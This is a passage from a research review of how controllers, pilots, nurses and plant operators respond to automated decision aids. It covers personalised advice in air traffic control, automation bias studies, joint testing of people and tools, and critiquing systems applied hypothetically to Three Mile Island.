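| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |

All three differences were statistically significant. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) had already reported the same pattern in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*. The thesis describes the difference in acceptance as nearly 33 percent, which is the relative increase; the absolute increase was 18 percentage points.

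Controllers still rejected about a quarter of the advice that matched their own solutions. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the follow-up project, reports 61 rejections out of 256, or 23.8 percent, while the thesis chapter on the experiment reports 64, or 25 percent.

Traffic level affected acceptance as much as whether the suggestion matched the controller's own solution. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of suggestions in busy scenarios and 57.0 percent in quiet ones. The original analysis suggests that time pressure may have led them to accept advice without fully evaluating it. In the thesis's closing discussion, Westin argues instead that they did evaluate it adequately, and that quiet traffic gave them time to try alternatives. The acceptance rates can't show which explanation is right, because every suggestion was safe and accepting one unchecked would have done no harm.

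Some of the 18-point gap in acceptance between controllers' own solutions and a colleague's could reflect a dislike of unusual solutions rather than a preference for one's own. In one of the four basic scenarios, 13 of the 16 controllers had consistently steered the same aircraft ahead of the other. Most controllers' own solution was therefore also the popular one, and a contrasting solution from a colleague would tend to be unusual. Testing this explanation would require a third kind of advice, based on what most controllers do.

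### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three explanations with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Controllers might solve the same conflict differently each time, they might be biased against advice from a computer, or the display might not have given them enough information to understand the advice.

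To test consistency, the researchers had each controller solve the same right-angle conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. They defined a repeated choice in four ways, such as moving the same aircraft first, or consistently sending it ahead of or behind the other. Every controller made the same choice at least three times out of four under at least one definition.

This standard is lenient. A controller who tossed a coin between "ahead" and "behind" would have a 62.5 percent chance of making the same choice at least three times out of four. About nine of the 14 controllers would therefore look consistent on that choice by chance, and the study found 11. The stronger evidence is that ten of the 14 were consistent all four times under at least one definition, although having four definitions made this more likely. Westin acknowledges that four repetitions were few and that about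 20 would have been better.

In the thesis, which also analysed the Irish recordings, controllers were fairly consistent about the broad plan but not about the direction or size of a turn. A replay reproduced all of those details, including ones the controller might not choose again. The controllers had also watched their original solutions play out and may have learned that some were poor, so rejecting one later could be a sign of good judgement.

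The test of bias against computers involved only the five experienced controllers. The researchers told them that some suggestions came from automation and others from an air traffic controller, but the same solutions appeared under both labels. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions. The only one they rejected was a controller's own solution, labelled as automated. With so few rejections, the experiment could not detect a bias. In questionnaires, the controllers rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and slightly more like their own.

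Two of the five also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. One participant explained that there had been no reason to distrust it. That was reasonable in this simulation, because the researchers had told everyone that the advice would always resolve the conflict. So a 95 percent acceptance rate partly reflects the controllers' trust in what they had been told.

The nine trainees tested two versions of the display. One showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed safe headings at every speed it could fly. Trainees found the fuller version easier to understand, but accepted advice equally often with both. They accepted 14 of 18 suggestions based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, which is only weak evidence of the effect seen at Shannon. The fuller display also seemed to encourage them to solve conflicts by changing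 speed, though three trainees accounted for most of this. Westin concludes that a solution recorded on one display may not match what the same controller would do on another.

Inconsistency has the most support of the three explanations. It also limits what personalisation can achieve. If controllers accept an exact copy of their own work only 75 percent of the time, a model that has to predict their preferences will probably not do much better.

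### Personal, group and optimised advice

A later project, MAHALO, included advice based on what most controllers do. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They discarded faulty data from two participants, leaving 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. These controllers were much more experienced than the Shannon group, averaging 21 years in the job in Italy and 17 in Sweden.

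Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, made up of six scenarios repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a heading change whenever it detected a conflict. Its proposals were of three kinds:

- **Personal advice** followed the individual controller's own pattern. The researchers had planned to train a machine-learning model on each controller, but had too little data. They derived each pattern by analysing the controller's six solutions to the conflict.
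- **Group advice** came from a neural network trained on the solutions of all the controllers together.
- **Optimised advice** ignored controllers' preferences. A learning algorithm looked for solutions that kept aircraft separated with the smallest detour.

Each kind of advice came with one of three levels of explanation. The lowest showed only the proposed heading, the middle added a diagram of the safe and unsafe headings, and the highest also added a short text stating how far apart the aircraft would pass. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two scenarios. They could accept a proposal, adjust the heading by a few degrees, or make a larger change. Only the Swedish controllers could reject a proposal, so "acceptance" in Italy measured how much a controller altered the advice.

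| | What controllers preferred |
|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | Optimised advice, which they mostly accepted as given. They tended to nudge the personal and group advice. |
| Italy, scenario B | No overall preference. With more explanation, agreement rose for group advice and fell for the other two kinds. |
| Sweden, scenario A | Personal and optimised advice over group advice, with personal advice mostly accepted as given. |
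| Sweden, scenario B | Personal and group advice, which they mostly accepted as given. They often altered the optimised advice. |

Personal advice clearly did better than group advice in only one of the four cases. In the second Swedish scenario the two did equally well, which fits the suspicion that MUFASA's effect came partly from how popular a solution was.

The Italian result does not show that controllers preferred a computer's solution to their own, because the personal advice did not feel personal to them. In the first Italian scenario, controllers agreed more strongly that the system had solved the conflict as they would have when it gave optimised advice than when it gave personal advice. This may be because most of them had varied their choice of aircraft, turn and distance across the six repetitions.

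In all three cases with a clear preference, controllers preferred the advice they considered most like their own solutions. This only loosely supports the idea behind strategic conformance. Controllers rated similarity straight after responding to the advice, so someone who had just accepted a proposal may have been inclined to see it as their own.

The "optimised" advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy, the algorithm gave advice early and aimed for the aircraft to pass 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles apart, depending on the scenario. In Sweden, it gave advice later than most of the personal patterns did and aimed for more than 10 nautical miles, twice the required minimum. Swedish controllers who altered this advice in the second scenario typically brought the aircraft closer together. They may simply have thought the detour was wasteful.

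To explore this, Westin and colleagues split the controllers by how close their usual passing distance was to the one the optimised advice aimed for. The closer group mostly responded more favourably, but the evidence is thin. Of 84 possible comparisons between the two groups (seven measures, three levels of explanation and four cases), 11 were significant, when about four would be expected by chance. At least one of the 11 went in the opposite direction.

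### When explanation lowers acceptance

Westin and colleagues expected fuller explanations to make controllers more receptive. They found no significant main effect of explanation, and the trend was in the opposite direction. In some cases, acceptance and agreement were highest when controllers saw only the proposed heading.

Their explanation is that the fuller versions let controllers see how far apart the aircraft would pass. A controller who likes to leave 6 miles and reads that the system is aiming for 10 has a specific reason to change the advice, but may not notice the difference when shown only a line on the screen. In the second Italian scenario with the full text, controllers whose preferences were close to the target typically left the distance unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.6 miles.

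If this is right, lower acceptance means the explanation worked. The researchers conclude that an explanation should help controllers make an informed decision, whether or not they agree with the system. This gives a plant buying an assistant reason to be wary of vendors who offer higher acceptance as proof that their explanations are good. But MAHALO did not measure whether the controllers' changes were improvements, so it cannot show that explanation helped them tell good advice from bad.

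### Safe advice cannot reveal overreliance

Accepting advice shows good judgement only if controllers also reject bad advice, and these experiments gave them little or none to reject. In MUFASA and its follow-up, every suggestion resolved the conflict and the researchers never varied the system's reliability, so neither study can be used to calculate an overreliance rate.

MAHALO is less explicit about safety. The optimised advice always aimed to keep aircraft more than the required 5 miles apart, but none of the seven measures recorded whether the advice or the controller's final decision was correct. The researchers also did not compare safe advice with deliberately unsafe advice.

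The rejections also do not measure underreliance. Controllers at Shannon rejected 25 percent of replays, but a controller who turns down one safe solution and implements another has not made an error.

Controllers at Shannon accepted their own solutions in 4.4 seconds on average and a colleague's in 5.0. Westin takes this as evidence that they chose deliberately, since someone who accepted everything blindly would be equally quick with both. The difference rules out blind acceptance of everything, but controllers might also have been quicker because the familiar solution looked right and they checked it less, which would be dangerous if it were wrong.

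The experiment also can't show whether the advice amplified controllers' beliefs. The suggestions were timed to arrive before controllers had settled on a solution, and nobody recorded controllers' confidence before and after seeing them. The replayed solutions matched what a controller had done weeks earlier, which was not necessarily what they were thinking when the suggestion appeared.

A fairly small change to MUFASA would fill much of this gap. The researchers could add a third aircraft to some scenarios so that the controller's usual solution created a new conflict, and make the colleague's solution fail equally often. If controllers missed more of the failures in their own solutions than in the colleague's, matching would have increased overreliance. If they missed fewer, Kirwan and Flynn would have been right that familiar advice makes faults easier to spot.

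### The case for personalised advice

Westin and his colleagues defend personalisation mainly because it reduces friction. A controller who recognises a solution can approve it quickly and move on to other traffic. A system that controllers use may also help more than a better one they ignore. The MAHALO paper adds that the best solution is partly subjective when controllers are managing their own workload, and that designers should avoid conflict between the system and the controller at such times.

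The measured benefits of matching are modest. In MUFASA, it saved about one second per suggestion. Controllers also accepted a colleague's contrasting solution 57 percent of the time, without an explanation of why it was better. Advice evidently does not have to match the controller's own solution to be useful.

The main drawback is that the controller loses an independent view. Advice that only echoes the controller's solution is no evidence that the solution is safe. The follow-up paper acknowledges that strategic conformance will sometimes just reproduce human errors. In the thesis, Westin warns that matching can raise trust regardless of how well the system performs, and that familiar behaviour could conceal poor performance. He adds that a personalised system must be able to disagree when the controller's preferred solution is unsuitable, and that this disagreement may improve safety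 more than matching does.

How serious the loss is depends on what the designer personalises. A controller's choice of which of two aircraft to turn is largely a matter of preference, and a system can copy it at little risk if it separately checks that the result is safe. But whether two aircraft are in conflict is a question of fact, and a system that learned to overlook the kinds of conflict a particular controller tends to overlook would be useless when that controller needed it. The same distinction applies in a nuclear plant's control room, where an assistant could reasonably adapt to the order in which an operator likes to review the instruments but should not adapt its view of whether a valve is open.

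The follow-up paper proposes another compromise, in which a new system at first suggests solutions close to the controller's own. As trust grows, it would match them less closely and act as a trainer, suggesting better ones. None of these experiments tested this. One risk is that controllers would get used to accepting the advice while it was familiar, and might go on accepting it just as quickly after it had changed.

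MAHALO suggests letting controllers adjust a few settings, especially the distance they prefer to leave between aircraft, within a system that otherwise optimises the solution. This looks like the more promising option because controllers would know exactly what had been personalised, and the system would still work out which aircraft to turn and when.

Personalisation also affects colleagues. Controllers often work in pairs and hand sectors over to one another, and whoever takes over needs to understand what the previous controller was doing and why. Westin recognises that standard procedures make this easier, and that systems which encourage individual styles could make it harder. For example, a controller who takes over a busy sector may find half a dozen aircraft making turns that the previous controller preferred.

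## When a wrong assistant misleads a capable operator

The controllers at Shannon received only safe suggestions. In other studies, researchers deliberately gave wrong advice to pilots, nurses and students who had enough information to work out the right answer, and many followed the advice anyway.

Wrong advice can displace an operator's sound judgement by directing their attention to some data and away from the rest, by changing how they interpret the data they do look at, or by replacing a check they would otherwise have made. The experiments date from the 1990s to 2025, and none used a language model as the aid. The aids gave alerts, routes, risk scores or recommended actions, but could not discuss them.

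### Missed problems and wrong actions

Psychologists who studied cockpit automation in the 1990s used the term *automation bias* for errors people make when they rely on an automated cue instead of checking for themselves. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes omission errors from commission errors. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem that the aid failed to report. For example, a monitor gives no warning that a relief valve is open, and nobody looks at the pipe temperature. In a commission error, the operator follows an incorrect instruction although other instruments contradict it. For example, the crew follows an instruction on the monitor to throttle the emergency injection while the system is losing water.

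Belief amplification means growing surer of a judgement already made, so unlike either error, it requires the operator to have held an opinion beforehand. All three can occur together. An operator who believes that a valve is shut may take the monitor's silence as agreement, become surer, and stop looking. An experiment that counts only missed problems and wrong actions cannot detect this change in confidence, and most of the older studies recorded no confidence ratings before and after the advice.

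### An unreliable aid beside reliable gauges

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both the benefits and harms of an aid. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. At the same time, they watched four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told this group that the gauges and map were always accurate but that the aid was not.

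The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the aid was right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed problems when the aid was silent (6 events) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong actions when the aid gave a wrong instruction (6 events) | 3.9 | (no instruction to follow) |
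| Correct responses overall (100 events) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid led to about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong, so by count the students did better with it. But the benefit would disappear if the errors it caused were, on average, nearly twice as harmful as the errors it prevented. In a plant, the difference in harm could easily be larger than that.

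Only one student in the aided group followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23 percent followed all six. On average, the group estimated that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when it was right 94 percent. Their general distrust of the aid evidently did not help them identify the wrong instructions. The joystick task also ran continuously, so every glance at a gauge took attention away from it, and the students were working for course credit with nothing at stake. Their error rates are weak evidence of how often a licensed operator would make the same mistakes.

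Skitka then asked whether people who follow a wrong instruction fail to look at the other instruments or look and discount them. Seventy students read 18 versions of a scenario in which an aircraft's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. Each version stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and the students chose which engine to shut down. On average they favored neither source, and they generally followed the more reliable one. Skitka concludes that wrong actions come mainly from a failure to check the other instruments.

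That conclusion fits the joystick task, but the written scenario gave the students both readings and both reliabilities, so they had no checking to do. An operator has to find the second reading, realise that it bears on the decision, and judge how far to trust it, and could go wrong at any of these steps. The scenario tested only the last step, in its easiest form.

### A second crew member and a reminder to verify

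Control rooms and cockpits have more than one person in them, but a second person may not catch what the first misses. Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs on the same task with the same kind of aid, and pairs did no better than individuals at noticing unannounced events or rejecting wrong instructions. Across the groups, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick likewise report in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) that teams and solo performers were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

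The experiment tested a second crew member under demanding conditions. The "co-pilot" had to solve 75 multiplication problems while helping to monitor the display, and only the "pilot" could press the buttons. A colleague who only had to check the instruments might have done better. Both students also saw the same aid, so its silence was equally misleading to both. Aeroperú Flight 603 had a similar problem with a shared faulty sensor, but in the experiment the gauges worked and either student could have read them.

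Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, but it made no difference. The word appeared beside right and wrong instructions alike, so participants couldn't use it to tell which ones needed checking, and checking all of them would have removed much of the aid's advantage. A language-model assistant that ends every answer with a reminder to confirm important information has the same problem.

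Explaining the two kinds of error to participants did help with one of them. Those who received this explanation followed 2.6 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training and 3.3 after training that told them they must verify. It did not reduce missed problems. That is understandable, because a wrong instruction at least gives a person something to check, whereas silence looks the same whether or not the aid has missed an event. (Training in which operators experience an aid's failures for themselves is a different matter, which a later section covers.)

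Professional pilots also made both kinds of error. Mosier and colleagues put pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but this finding came from a post hoc analysis and may only mean that careful pilots also tend to feel responsible. The study therefore gives little reason to expect that telling plant operators they are accountable for the outcome will be enough.

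The pilots were also likely to "remember" cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. An operator who has accepted a diagnosis may therefore not only fail to check it but also report later, in good faith, that the instruments confirmed it. An assistant that asks what the operator saw could then base its next answer on a false observation.

### A poor route suggested first

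Pilots can check an aid's advice and still follow it when it is bad. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten had a system that only let them sketch routes and see the resulting fuel use and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set for turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as the problem appeared.

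The first case had several reasonable solutions. In each of the two groups with computer-generated routes, nine of the ten pilots accepted the computer's route, which passed fairly close to a storm. Only two of the pilots who sketched their own routes chose the same one, and six chose one that stayed further away. Layton and colleagues traced the difference to what the pilots had looked at. Pilots who sketched a route leg by leg had to zoom in on the map at the point where the aircraft could turn towards its destination. There they could see how close the turn would bring them to the forecast storm, and they began to consider that the forecast might be wrong. Most pilots with a computer-generated route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine. They could have zoomed in too, but nothing in the task led them to do so.

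The researchers chose the third case, a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the computer's suggestion was poor. It sent the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms that might merge, when a route further west was better. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, which no experienced pilot would do.

| System | Chose the poor eastern route | Explored more than one general direction in detail |
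|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Computer route on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The difference between one pilot in ten and four in ten could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.30 on Fisher's exact test), so it doesn't support a firm conclusion. How the pilots reached their decisions is more useful. Those who received the automatic suggestion explored the most, so they had not accepted it blindly. Several of them worked out the western route, saw that it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, and rejected it. This was the only alternative they had considered, and they then fell back on the computer's route without examining the uncertain weather around it as carefully.

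The pilots had come to treat the suggested eastern route as the default. They held a fault in the western route against it, but kept the eastern route because they had not looked for its main fault. One pilot who chose the eastern route after the automatic suggestion said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western one. He evidently knew enough about weather but had not applied that knowledge when choosing. The pilot who chose the same poor route without any suggestion also preferred the western one afterwards, so people can make this mistake unaided.

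Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" a shallow label for this behaviour because it describes the outcome without explaining the pilots' reasoning. Telling these pilots to consider alternatives would have been a poor remedy, because nearly all of them already did. They needed to check the suggested route for the same kinds of fault that had led them to reject the other one.

The aid also had clear benefits. In Case 2, four of the ten sketching pilots chose a southern route that burned about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer than the northern one, partly because three of them never looked at the wind map. Of the 20 pilots with access to computer-generated routes, 19 went north. Removing the suggestions to prevent the bad choices in Case 3 would bring back errors like these.

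### Being told the condition or the action

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared two kinds of display in simulated landing approaches on which ice formed on the aircraft. A *status display* shows the pilot what is wrong, and a *command display* shows which action to take. The distinction matters with icing because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite control movements. The advice came from a "smart icing system", which measures the effect of ice on the aircraft's performance and control during flight (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002).

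Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 approaches. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. Both displays helped pilots handle icing when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with a display did worse than those without one. The drop in performance was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and her co-author conclude that status displays may be preferable to command displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

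One likely reason wrong commands misled pilots more than wrong status displays is that a pilot who reads "ice on the tail" still has to choose a response, and may notice while choosing that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should with an iced tail. A pilot given a command doesn't have to make that choice. Similarly, an operator who is told that the pipe downstream of the relief valve is hot can compare that with other readings before deciding what to do, whereas an assistant that says to close the block valve has already made the decision. But wrong status displays also made pilots perform worse, and working out an action from a description takes time. With nine pilots in each group, the experiment can't show how much safety a control room would gain by preferring descriptions.

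### Nurses with a misleading risk score

The largest of these experiments tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Morey, Rayo and Woods published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* and describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. A good rating was high for a patient heading for an emergency and low for any other patient.

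Every case came with a chart of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. Participants saw it in four forms:

- the chart with no AI assistance;
- the chart with a percentage from an AI program, predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention;
- the chart with AI annotations that highlighted data relevant to the patient's condition;
- the chart with both the prediction and the annotations.

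The program did very well on some of the ten cases and was badly wrong on others. Compared with working without AI, participants performed 53 to 67 percent better when its predictions were most correct and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading.

The article for general readers gives no formula for its figure of 120 percent worse. The figure cannot refer to the share of patients judged correctly, because nobody can lose more than all of their correct answers. An invented example shows two other possible meanings. Suppose that without AI, nurses rate their concern on a ten-point scale at 7 for emergency patients and 3 for other patients. If performance means the 4-point gap between those ratings, 120 percent worse turns it into −0.8, and the nurses are now slightly more worried about the stable patients. If performance instead means distance from the ideal rating, nurses who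 are 3 points off without AI end up 6.6 points off. Either way, the ratings have become useless or worse, which agrees with the report by Morey and colleagues that nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

The percentages also apply only to the cases where the program was at its best and its worst, so its average effect in a hospital would depend on how often each kind of case arose. A program that misled people only rarely could still raise average performance, which is why Morey and colleagues object to judging such tools by an average.

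The program was weak on some cases that nurses found easy, but participants did not reliably recognise when its predictions were wrong. Misleading predictions worsened their judgement of cases that people without AI handled well. In principle, an experienced nurse who knew about the program's weaknesses could have overruled it on the cases where it was weak.

Adding explanatory annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the predicted outcome. Annotations alone affected judgement in the same direction as predictions, helping in some cases and misleading in others, but less strongly. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the annotations. The design therefore cannot separate the effect of the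 percentage from the effect of the large red bar, and a plainer display might have been less misleading.

Morey and colleagues argue that the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, and that they were neither lazy nor deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. Their situation was closer to that of the pilots with the poor route than to that of the students who didn't look at their gauges, because the evidence was on the same screen as the prediction. Still, participants may not have examined the data on the screen, and their concern ratings cannot show what they looked at.

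The study has limits as evidence about operators. Most participants were undergraduates with varying clinical training, and only 12 were licensed nurses, too few to show that qualified staff would respond the same way. The analysis did account for differences in clinical experience. Participants rated records of past patients rather than caring for patients themselves. They could also see the advice when they rated each case, so the study cannot show whether misleading advice changed a sound opinion or kept one from forming.

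### Conflicting guidance in a simulated control room

In a process-control experiment at the Politecnico di Torino, people often stopped using the AI when there was an apparent conflict. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, in which 92 people, mostly final-year master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. After an hour of training, they handled three faults, such as a failed pressure controller on a methanol tank. One group had paper procedures and unranked alarms, a second had paper procedures and alarms ranked by priority, and a third had on-screen procedures. The fourth had on-screen procedures and an AI system that recommended actions.

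The experiment included no deliberately wrong recommendations, so it cannot show how often people would have followed one. Many participants preferred the on-screen procedures and used the AI only when time was short. Some tried to follow both. The procedures and the AI gave much of the same information in different forms, and participants who thought they conflicted sometimes trusted the AI less and stopped using it. Others skipped crucial steps while following the AI, or didn't immediately notice that it had made a suggestion.

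An assistant that challenges operators will create conflict by design. The Torino observations suggest that some operators will respond by no longer using the assistant, and so will miss its later correct objections. Human advice was little more effective under pressure. In the third scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but with many other alarms active, none did.

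Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's suggestions at first and encouraging operators to use them only when they feel unable to resolve the problem alone. This would protect capable operators from a misleading first suggestion. But an operator who is confident in a wrong diagnosis feels able to resolve the problem alone. The crew at Three Mile Island thought for two hours that they understood what was happening, and under this rule they might never have asked for the AI's suggestions. The recommendation is also based on observation, as the experiment did not compare hidden suggestions with visible ones.

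### Testing people and assistant together

In 2020, Morey, Rayo and Woods developed Joint Activity Testing, a procedure for finding this kind of failure before an organisation adopts a tool. It measures how people perform with the tool on increasingly difficult cases, chosen so that the tool does well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists two minimum requirements from the nurse study: evaluators should measure people and AI together, and they should cover the full range from strong to weak AI performance. Morey and colleagues add that evaluators should examine these levels separately, and that fixing the failures a test reveals will not make a system safe, because others will remain. People also need to be able to recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted.

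The method is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, and most of the team's projects have had only 20 to 30 participants. It was also designed for tools whose output does not depend on the user's opinion. To test an assistant that echoes or challenges operators, researchers have to vary the operator's belief as well as the quality of the advice. They could do this in a plant simulator.

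1. **Run the scenarios without the assistant.** Use faults with a known cause, and record how often crews diagnose each one correctly. This supplies the baseline that the nurse study got from its charts without AI.
2. **Seed false beliefs in some runs.** A handover note might state that a pressure transmitter has been drifting, when the transmitter is sound and a valve is open. In matching runs, the note would be accurate or would not mention the transmitter.
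3. **Record the operator's diagnosis and confidence before the assistant comments.** Some operators will see through the false note, so researchers should sort each run by what the operator actually believed.
4. **Randomly assign the assistant's response.** It might agree, object or say nothing about the diagnosis. If it objects to a correct diagnosis, the challenge is false, and it should cite a real reading that seems to support it, such as a rising pressurizer level. A false challenge that no competent operator would believe tests very little.
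5. **Vary how good the evidence is.** Some correct challenges should rest on a decisive reading and others on a weak one, and the same should go for the false challenges. This corresponds to the strong, moderate and poor AI performance in the original method.
6. **Follow the operator after the reply.** Record which instruments they check, what they finally conclude and do, how confident they are, and how long they take to reverse a mistake.
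7. **Report each combination separately.** Correct operators who meet a false challenge should never be averaged with mistaken operators who meet a sound one.

Operators who believe the false note may be less experienced or more tired than those who see through it, so comparing the two groups would mix the assistant's effect with differences between the people. Assigning the assistant's response at random lets researchers fairly compare agreement, objection and silence among the operators who were wrong, with silence as the neutral comparison.

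Twenty crews completing six scenarios each would give only 120 runs, or about 20 for each of the six combinations of first diagnosis and response if the false notes work half the time. If crews gave way to 10 of 20 false challenges, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. A sample this size would be enough to detect a collapse like the nurses' but too small to choose between two fairly good assistants.

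Crews would also learn to ignore an assistant that often challenged them wrongly, so a test with many false challenges would make the assistant look safer than it is. Skitka kept each kind of failure to six events in 100. A simulator session cannot fit in 100 serious faults, so a plant might have to spread the false challenges over many months of ordinary training. Asking operators for a first diagnosis is also a problem, because they may defend an opinion more firmly once they have stated it.

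### Telling a good challenge from a bad one

The result that matters most from such a test is how much more readily operators accept good challenges than bad ones. Suppose an assistant raises *G* challenges against mistaken judgements and *B* against correct ones. Operators give way to a share *h* of the good challenges and a share *f* of the bad ones. On yes-or-no questions, giving way to a good challenge corrects an error and giving way to a bad one creates an error, so

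change in the number of correct judgements = hG − fB

If operators cannot tell the two kinds of challenge apart, h equals f, and the challenges help only when G is larger than B. If the assistant judges independently of the operator, G is larger than B exactly when the assistant is more accurate than the operator. A novice who is right 70 percent of the time can therefore gain from such an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, even if the novice gives way to its challenges at random.

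If an expert is right 98 percent of the time, the same assistant would raise 18 good challenges and 98 bad ones in 1,000 judgements. An expert who gave way to half of each would correct 9 errors and make 49 new ones, and accuracy would fall from 98 to 94 percent. To improve accuracy, the expert must accept good challenges more than 5.4 times as readily as bad ones. An expert who accepts 80 percent of the good ones must therefore accept fewer than 15 percent of the bad ones.

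Little is known about whether professionals can discriminate that well. The nurse study is discouraging because its participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions even with the relevant data in front of them. The results from Skitka's written scenarios are more encouraging, since people chose sensibly when they could see both sources side by side and knew how reliable each was. An assistant in a control room could show the contrary reading next to the one the operator is relying on, but in an unfamiliar fault it could seldom state truthfully how reliable each reading was.

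Operators can test some challenges without much skill in judging arguments. If an assistant says a relief valve may be open, the operator can read the temperature of the pipe downstream of it, or close the block valve and watch the pressure. But if the assistant only offers a different interpretation of the same readings, the operator has nothing new to check, and a fluent language model could argue equally well for a wrong interpretation or a right one.

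## Assistants that criticise the operator's plan

An operator can check an objection more easily if it concerns something they have just done. A *critiquing system*, or critic, is a decision aid that lets the person work first, then comments only on apparent errors or omissions. The spelling checker is the most familiar example. Engineers have also built critics for anaesthesia, trauma care, kitchen design and the placement of antennas on warships.

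### How a critic works and where it fails

*Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a report for Canada's defence research agency, contrasts critics with expert systems. An expert system takes a description of a problem and returns its own solution, whereas a critic also takes the person's solution and returns comments on it. The critic does this in four steps, each of which can go wrong.

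First, the critic has to observe the work. This is simple when the person types a plan into the same software. In a control room, the critic could read the instruments and log every control action, but the crew may only say their diagnosis aloud. If the critic has to wait for someone to write the diagnosis down, the crew may act on it before the critic comments.

Next, the critic infers what the operator is trying to do. Irandoust notes that a critic without at least a limited understanding of the user's intentions can only comment on features that any solution would share. But the same action can serve different plans. An operator who reduces the emergency injection may think the system is too full, or may have fixed the leak and be following the next step of the procedure. If the critic infers the wrong plan, it will object to something the operator doesn't intend.

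The critic then compares the plan with its own knowledge in one of two ways. A *comparative* critic works out its own solution and reports any difference above a set threshold. ATTENDING, a critic for anaesthesia, broke the anaesthetist's plan into goals and subgoals and checked each against its own solution, from the top down. An *analytical* critic looks for known faults without working out a solution. JANUS, a critic for kitchen design, had rules against undesirable arrangements of units but could not find every problem in a design.

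Comparative critics tend to treat a valid alternative as a mistake. This would constantly irritate air traffic controllers, who often have several right ways to resolve a conflict. Comparative critics can also lead people to make their work more like the system's. Analytical critics leave more room for the person's own approach, but they miss any fault that no rule covers.

Finally, the critic comments. It may report an error, point out an omission or suggest an alternative. If a comparative critic's solution is fundamentally different from the person's, it may only be able to state that its own achieves good results, without explaining what is wrong with the other. The operator then has a disagreement but nothing to check. (How often a critic should interrupt is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

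A critic that finds no discrepancy stays silent, and the operator may take that silence as agreement. The silence should reassure the operator only to the extent that the critic is able to notice the error in question.

### A critic at Three Mile Island

Suppose a critic had been connected to the instruments and controls at Three Mile Island. A few minutes into the accident, it records that the operators have cut back the emergency injection while the water level in the pressurizer is rising. It infers that they believe the cooling system holds too much water and want to stop the pressurizer from filling. But too much water should raise the pressure along with the level, and the pressure is low. A relief valve stuck open at the top of the pressurizer would explain both readings.

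The critic displays a short comment saying that the low pressure doesn't fit the crew's diagnosis and that the pipe downstream of the relief valve is hot. It suggests closing the block valve and watching the pressure. An operator sees that the relief valve's light is out and replies that the valve is shut. If the critic has the wiring diagram, it can answer that the light only shows whether the valve has power.

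The operator then objects that the pipe was already hot before the accident because of a small leak. This is a good objection, and the critic has no reading that refutes it. But closing the block valve is a low-risk test, so the critic can justify the test without proving the operator wrong about the pipe.

The exchange depends on knowing that a high level with low pressure can mean an open valve. A comparative critic built from the operators' own training, even one with a complete model of the accepted procedure, would also have cut back the injection and so found nothing to criticise in their plan. An analytical critic with a single correct rule drawn from the Davis-Besse incident 18 months earlier would have objected.

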